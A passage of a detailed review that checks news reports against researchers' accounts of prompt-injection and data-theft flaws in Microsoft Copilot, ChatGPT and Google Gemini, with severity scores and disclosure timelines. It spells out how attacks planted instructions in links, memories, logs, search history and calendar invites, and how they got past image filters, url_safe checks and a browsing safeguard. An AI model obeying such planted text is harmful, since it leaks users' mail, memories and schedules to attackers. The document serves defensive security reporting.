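- **Connected tools:** A malicious server can misuse a feature of the Model Context Protocol to use up a company's AI quota, call tools in secret or steal data.
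- **Spending controls:** A flaw involving the code editor Cursor and Amazon's AI service Bedrock could let ordinary users change budget limits and leak access tokens.

The ninth entry includes Slack AI, along with products such as Notion AI and Anthropic's Claude Cowork. The list also includes GATEBLEED, a different kind of attack in which someone with access to a server measures how long its AI hardware takes to perform certain operations and infers what data the developers used to train a model. The Hacker News does not separate GATEBLEED from the prompt injection flaws or give a discovery date or repair status for any entry. The list shows how many kinds of product are affected, but readers cannot tell which are still at risk.

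The article concludes that "prompt injections remain a persistent risk" and recommends "layered defenses". It advises companies not to run sensitive tools with high privileges and to limit AI agents' access to critical business information. Reprompt supports this advice, because one of Copilot's safeguards failed as soon as the assistant repeated a request. Dor Yardeni of Varonis, quoted in the article, also warns against opening links from unknown sources, even when they seem to lead to a legitimate site. This is sensible but hard to follow at workplaces where people exchange Microsoft links all day.

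### SearchLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2026

The Hacker News correctly reported that Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the enterprise product. Five months after Reprompt, however, Varonis showed that the same kind of link also worked there. Taler had not expected it to, because enterprise customers are supposed to have additional protections.

The target was Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's emails, meetings and files. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains how the attack combined three weaknesses:

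1. The link contained a prompt in its "q" part. Copilot treated this as instructions, searched the victim's mailbox and put the title of an email into an image address.
2. Microsoft converted images in Copilot's answers into harmless text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived and had already requested the image. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two events happens first.
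3. The Content Security Policy blocked images from unknown servers but allowed them from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's search-by-image function fetches a picture from whatever address it receives. The browser therefore contacted Bing, and Bing contacted the attacker's server, which logged the email title.

Bing served the same purpose here as Teams had in EchoLeak. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak a year earlier, but its list of permitted addresses still included a service that would forward a request anywhere.

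Varonis demonstrated the attack by stealing an email's subject line. Some services put login codes there, so the subject line alone can be enough for an attacker who is trying to log in at that moment. Varonis says the attack could also reach anything else the victim had permission to see, including the text of emails, meeting notes and files in SharePoint and OneDrive.

The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw* (2026) appeared on 15 June, the same day as Varonis's account. It describes what the victim had to do more exactly than the site's EchoLeak report, mentioning the single click in both the headline and the first sentence. It also explains that Varonis had presented a proof of concept and that nobody had observed a real attack. Customers had nothing to install. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) had already announced on 4 June that the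 company had fully mitigated the flaw, listed as CVE-2026-42824. Neither Microsoft nor Varonis says when the flaw was first reported to Microsoft, so it is unclear how long it stayed open afterwards.

The Hacker News notes that Microsoft labelled the flaw critical but gave it a CVSS score of only 6.5, while the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5. The label comes from Microsoft's own severity scale, which is separate from CVSS. The two scores differ because of the click, as Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) points out in explaining Microsoft's lower figure. Both assessments put the impact at 3.6. Microsoft recorded that the attack needs the victim to do something, which gives 2.8 for exploitability. The NVD recorded that it does not, which gives 3.9. CVSS adds the unrounded figures and rounds the sum up to the next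 tenth:

- Microsoft: 6.43, rounded up to 6.5
- NVD: 7.48, rounded up to 7.5

Microsoft's score fits the published attack better, since nothing happens until the victim clicks. The NVD assessed the flaw on 8 June, a week before Varonis publicly explained the attack.

The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* disputes the figure of 7.5 and says the NVD's entry also shows 6.5. The change history in CVEfeed's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) supports The Hacker News. It shows Microsoft's assessment on 4 June and a second one, which lists no user interaction, four days later.

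These severity scores depend on judgement. The NVD gave both EchoLeak and SearchLeak 7.5, but Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 and SearchLeak 6.5. Part of the gap is because SearchLeak requires the user to click and EchoLeak doesn't. Microsoft also counted a change of scope for EchoLeak but not for SearchLeak, although both attacks sent Copilot's data out through another Microsoft service.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another one-click attack on Copilot Personal, which could take data from connected apps such as Gmail. Microsoft had already known of the attack for about a month when The Hacker News reported the Reprompt fix in January, but did not patch it until 18 August 2026.

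## Flaws in ChatGPT and Google Gemini

Less than a month after publishing his ASCII smuggling attack on Copilot, Johann Rehberger presented another attack that made ChatGPT leak a user's current and future conversations. The Hacker News reported on it, and later on flaws that the security companies Tenable and Miggo had found in ChatGPT and in Gemini, Google's assistant. It is unconfirmed whether Lakshmanan wrote any of these articles.

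### SpAIware and ChatGPT's memory, September 2024

ChatGPT can save details about a user, such as a name or a preferred style of answer, and use them in later chats. OpenAI began testing this memory feature in February 2024, and it is on by default. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes how Rehberger used a Google document and an image to plant false memories, sometimes dozens at once. Web pages were harder, because ChatGPT at first refused to save anything while browsing. He got past this a few times with a page that asked for a picture and a memory together. He concluded that the obstacle was a defence in the model that clever wording could overcome, rather than a fixed rule.

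For SpAIware, Rehberger planted an instruction instead of a false fact. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* sets out the steps:

1. The user asks ChatGPT to analyse a document or web page that contains the attacker's text.
2. ChatGPT follows the text and saves an instruction as a memory.
3. In every later chat, the memory makes ChatGPT add an image to its answers, with the conversation in the image's address.
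4. The app loads the image, which can be invisible, and so sends the conversation to the attacker's server.

According to Tenable's *HackedGPT*, ChatGPT adds saved memories to its system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. An attacker's text that first reached the model as outside data therefore also gains authority once it is saved, because it returns in the next chat alongside the developer's instructions. Rehberger later extended this attack at the Black Hat Europe conference. *Trust No AI* describes how he planted a memory that made ChatGPT keep checking a central server for new instructions, which an attacker could change at any time.

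OpenAI had known for more than a year that images could leak data, because Rehberger reported it in April 2023. In December 2023 it introduced url_safe, which checks whether ChatGPT may display a given address. But each app had to run the check itself, and only the web version did. The iPhone app remained vulnerable, and OpenAI released the Android and macOS apps in 2024 without the check.

The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* describes the attack accurately, including the user's part in it. It calls the flaw "now-patched" and reports that OpenAI fixed it in version 1.2024.247 "by closing out the exfiltration vector". This is correct, but readers could easily mistake it for a complete fix. The update stopped the macOS app from sending data out through images but, as Rehberger states on his own page, did not stop web pages from planting memories. A planted memory could still give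 the user false information or distort later answers. TechSpot and TechRadar's *Hacker creates false memories in ChatGPT to steal victim data* therefore called the fix partial. The Hacker News quotes Rehberger's advice to check stored memories regularly but does not explain why users still need to.

The article also omits how OpenAI first responded. When Rehberger reported in May 2024 that outside text could plant memories, OpenAI closed the report as a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability. He disagreed, because an attacker who can add or delete a user's memories is tampering with that user's data. In June he sent a demonstration of the whole attack, including the theft, and OpenAI released the fix in September. Microsoft had handled ASCII smuggling much the same way.

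The Hacker News quotes OpenAI only on how the memory feature works. The quotation explains that deleting a chat does not delete the memories from it, so a victim could not remove SpAIware that way. CyberGuy's *How a researcher hacked ChatGPT’s memory to expose a major security flaw* quotes OpenAI on the wider problem of prompt injection, which the company calls "an area of ongoing research".

### Tenable's seven findings in ChatGPT, November 2025

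By the time Tenable examined ChatGPT, OpenAI had separated browsing from private data. ChatGPT passed web pages to a second model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories or earlier messages. An instruction injected into a web page therefore reached a model that had no private data to steal.

Tenable's researchers bypassed the separation by making SearchGPT pass on the instruction. They put their text in a blog comment and asked ChatGPT to summarise the post. SearchGPT read the comment and ended its summary with instructions for ChatGPT. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT reread the conversation, found the instructions in what looked like its own earlier answer, and followed them. Tenable calls this "conversation injection". A display fault on the ChatGPT website helped hide the attack by omitting most of the text on the first line of a code block.

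ChatGPT then had to send the data out through images, whose addresses had to pass the url_safe check. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) explains that the check always accepted addresses at Bing. Links in Bing's search results begin with Bing's own address and forward the browser to the listed site, so url_safe would accept such a link to any site in Bing's index. SearchLeak later used Bing for the same purpose.

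These links are fixed, so an attacker cannot add stolen text to them. Tenable instead had Bing index a separate page for each letter of the alphabet. To send the word "Hello", ChatGPT displayed five images, one for each letter, and the attacker's server recorded which pages received a request. The method has limits that Rehberger had noticed in 2023. A browser may reuse a stored copy of a file it has fetched, so the second "l" might never reach the server. The requests may also arrive in the wrong order.

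Another attack did not require the user to open a malicious link or choose a malicious page. The researchers built websites on obscure subjects, including one about their own team under a joke name, and asked ChatGPT about the team. SearchGPT found the site and followed the instructions there. Tenable's *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how the site recognised OpenAI's search program and showed the instructions only to it, while Bing and human visitors received a harmless page. Tenable calls the attack zero-click, although, as with EchoLeak, the victim has to ask a question. The researchers' site also had little competition on its subject. Tenable suggests that attackers could push a page up the rankings for more popular searches, but does not report trying it.

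The simplest finding was that ChatGPT, like Copilot, accepted a prompt in the "q" part of a link and submitted it automatically. Tenable reported this to OpenAI in April 2025, more than four months before Varonis reported Reprompt to Microsoft.

The Hacker News (2025) lists all seven findings and adds that OpenAI "has since addressed some of them", without identifying which. Tenable's November account is also vague about this, but the company had already published separate advisories with dates and severity ratings. These include *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) and *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, which covers using blog comments and conversation injection to plant and steal memories.

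| Flaw | Tenable's severity rating | Full report to OpenAI | Fix listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass of url_safe through Bing | Medium | 10 December 2024 | None |
| Injection through search results | Medium | 30 December 2024 | None |
| Injection into memories | Medium | 30 December 2024 | None |
| Prompt in a link | High | 15 April 2025 | 11 July 2025 |

The link flaw is the only one with a documented fix, which took two attempts. OpenAI announced on 30 April that it had rolled out a fix to everyone, but Tenable found on 6 May that the attack still worked. In July, three days before Tenable's planned publication date, OpenAI replied that it had improved its address check and restricted automatic submission.

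Tenable had trouble getting OpenAI to accept its report of the memory flaw. OpenAI referred the company three times to an outside bug-reporting platform that it could not use, before a staff member confirmed that Tenable had the right email address. Tenable then asked for updates six times between January and March 2025, and its advisory records no reply.

The status of the Bing bypass in November 2025 is less clear than the table suggests. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* reports that OpenAI tightened url_safe around August 2025 and so stopped the attacks Rehberger had shown at Black Hat. Tenable describes those attacks as similar to its own, yet it wrote in November that several of its demonstrations still worked in ChatGPT 5. One of them used the Bing bypass, but Tenable does not give its test dates.

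The Hacker News gives no severity ratings or reporting dates and does not quote OpenAI. It calls the findings a "new set", although Tenable had published the search advisory on 24 March, more than seven months earlier. It attributes them to "GPT-4o and GPT-5 models", but Tenable did most of its work on GPT-4o and demonstrated the memory attack only on that model. Several of the faults were in the software around the model, such as the address check and the display of code, so replacing the model would not have removed them.

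A bigger weakness of the article is that it lists seven separate items, although the most serious attack needed several together. To steal private data, an attacker needed both conversation injection, to control ChatGPT, and the Bing links, to send the data out. The Hacker News barely mentions SearchGPT and does not explain that OpenAI had kept private data away from it. As with Lakshmanan's EchoLeak article, readers learn what the attackers could do but not which safeguards they had to defeat.

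The article then lists eight other attacks on AI tools and turns to studies of training data. In one, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a hidden trigger in models by adding just 250 malicious documents to their training data. The article doesn't distinguish this kind of attack, which alters the model itself, from prompt injection, which changes only the model's input.

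OpenAI has since described a stricter version of url_safe in a 2026 paper. ChatGPT may open addresses that OpenAI's crawler has found on the public web or that the user has typed, but not new ones that the model has composed. This blocks the usual trick of attaching private data to an address. OpenAI and Rehberger both acknowledge that it does not fully block Tenable's method, which uses one existing page per letter. Rehberger estimates that 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit, would be enough to spell out a message, and suggests that ChatGPT refuse to visit the same address twice in one session.

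The new rule covers only web addresses. In March 2026, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* described another route, from the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code to the public internet. A single malicious prompt could leak messages and uploaded files through this route.

### Plugin flaws from March 2024

An earlier Hacker News article on ChatGPT also concerned stolen accounts and data, but the cause was flawed plugins rather than prompt injection. The research team Salt Labs had found mistakes in how plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services, handled logins and installation. Vumetric's *Third-Party ChatGPT Plugins Could Lead to Account Takeovers* (2024) lists the article under 15 March 2024, and Vulners, a database of security flaws, holds a copy.

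ChatGPT did not check that the user had started a plugin's installation, so an attacker could trick someone into installing a malicious plugin that captured their data. PluginLab, a framework for building plugins, issued login codes without checking who was asking, so an attacker could get another person's code and use ChatGPT to read that person's private GitHub projects. In several other plugins, an attacker could steal login details with a malicious link. Developers can fix such flaws with ordinary checks on identity and web addresses because none of them depends on prompt injection.

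The Hacker News reports that there was no evidence anyone had used the PluginLab flaw to compromise user data, but does not mention a fix. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT plugin flaws could have allowed hackers to take over other accounts*, Salt had notified OpenAI and the other companies, and claimed that the flaws were fixed quickly. OpenAI was abandoning plugins anyway, and users could not install new ones from 19 March.

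### Three flaws in Gemini, September 2025

Google had already restricted the images and links Gemini could display, which closed the route SpAIware had used in ChatGPT. Tenable therefore looked for less obvious places to insert instructions and a way to send data out without displaying anything. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes one flaw in each of three Gemini products.

Gemini Cloud Assist helps Google Cloud customers understand their logs, the records a server keeps of each request. A request normally includes a line naming the visitor's browser, but the sender can write anything there and doesn't need an account. Tenable put instructions in that line. When a mock victim asked Gemini to explain the log entry, the explanation included a phishing link, and the injected text stayed hidden unless the victim opened a section of extra details. Google stopped displaying clickable links in log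 summaries. Tenable also proposed a more damaging version, in which Gemini would look up badly configured access rights and put them in a link, but wrote only that this "should be possible".

The second flaw affected a version of Gemini that tailored its answers to the user's search history. A malicious website could make a visitor's browser run Google searches, some of which were instructions to Gemini, and Google saved them in the history. When Gemini later read the instructions, it offered a link containing the user's saved information or location. If the user clicked the link, the attacker received that data. Long searches did not work, so Tenable split the instructions among several searches. Google withdrew the vulnerable model and continued to strengthen the personalisation feature.

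Tenable found that Gemini's browsing tool could leak a user's saved information without a link. The researchers tried to get Gemini to open an address containing that information, but it treated a plain request as suspicious. They then used "Show thinking", a feature that displays Gemini's intermediate steps, to see how Gemini worded its calls to the tool. When they copied that wording, Gemini filled in the private data and contacted their server. An attacker would still have needed a way to deliver the instruction. Google now blocks this kind of leak when the instruction comes from indirect prompt injection.

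Tenable's advisory on this flaw, *Gemini Browsing Tool*, rates it high severity. Tenable reported the flaw on 16 April 2025, Google announced a fix on 18 June, and Tenable confirmed the next day that the attack no longer worked. Google also paid a bounty for the report. The fix took about two months, compared with five for EchoLeak.

The Hacker News' *Google Gemini AI Flaws* (2025) correctly reports that Google had patched all three flaws, but gives no dates or severity ratings and does not quote Google. It mentions the change to log summaries but describes the other repairs only as further hardening, without saying that Google withdrew a model and blocked the browsing leak.

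The article also merges details that Tenable keeps apart. It reports that "the vulnerabilities" could send out data without Gemini displaying links or images, but this was true only of the browsing flaw. The other two demonstrations ended with a link for the victim to click. The article's description of the log flaw combines the services that record an attacker's request with those that Gemini itself can consult, such as Google's inventory of a customer's cloud resources. An administrator who wanted to know which systems a stranger could write to would therefore get the wrong list.

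It ends with an attack that used a PDF with white text on a white background against the AI agent in Notion, a note-taking program. PromptArmor had warned of the same trick in Slack a year earlier.

### The calendar invitation, January 2026

Miggo Security found a way to steal data from Gemini without a web address or an outside server. To answer questions about a user's Google Calendar, Gemini reads the titles, times, guests and descriptions of events. Anyone who can send the user an invitation can therefore give Gemini text to read.

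Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) quotes Miggo's account at length. The attack ran as follows:

1. The attacker sends an invitation with instructions in the description. Nothing happens yet.
2. Days later, perhaps, the user asks Gemini whether they are free on Saturday.
3. Gemini loads the relevant events, including the attacker's, and follows the instructions. It summarises the user's meetings on a chosen day, private ones included, and writes the summary into the description of a new event.
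4. Gemini tells the user that the time is free.

The attacker then reads the summary in the new calendar event. This works only if the attacker can see the event, which Miggo reports was possible in "many enterprise calendar configurations". Restrictions on images and links would not have helped, because the data never left Google's service.

The instructions were also hard to filter. Asking an assistant to summarise a day's meetings and create an event is a normal request, and only its origin made it harmful. Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, contrasts this with older attacks such as SQL injection, where a filter can search for suspicious patterns of characters.

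The Hacker News (2026) explains the steps clearly and includes the condition about calendar settings. But it quotes Eliyahu's claim that the attack worked "without any direct user interaction", and two paragraphs later describes the question the user has to ask. Eliyahu may mean the user did not have to open or accept the invitation. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* contains the same contradiction.

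The article gives no severity rating and reports only that the issue "has since been addressed following responsible disclosure". Security Boulevard and SecurityWeek add that Google confirmed the flaw, but neither says when it was reported or fixed. The Hacker News quotes Google only on another matter, weaknesses in its Vertex AI cloud service that the security firm XM Cyber found and Google considered to be "working as intended". It also repeats that Reprompt bypassed enterprise security controls, this time attributing the account to Varonis.

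The Hacker News also lists a flaw that closely resembles Miggo's. The security firm Praetorian had made an assistant write its hidden instructions into the fields of a form, and warned that any field, log or file an assistant can write to may be used to extract data. A calendar event is one such place, but The Hacker News does not point out the connection.

*Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) had already described attacks on Gemini assistants through calendar invitations, which the researchers reported to Google on 22 February 2025. The paper's subtitle describes the attacks as practical and dangerous, but Google calls the scenarios "theoretical" in a response that the paper reproduces. Google also says there that it had introduced a classifier to filter out malicious instructions and had "substantially hardened" its assistants against such attacks. Miggo's invitation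 still worked on Gemini. The Hacker News does not mention the earlier attacks, and neither it nor the other two outlets explains whether the classifier examined Miggo's text and let it through.
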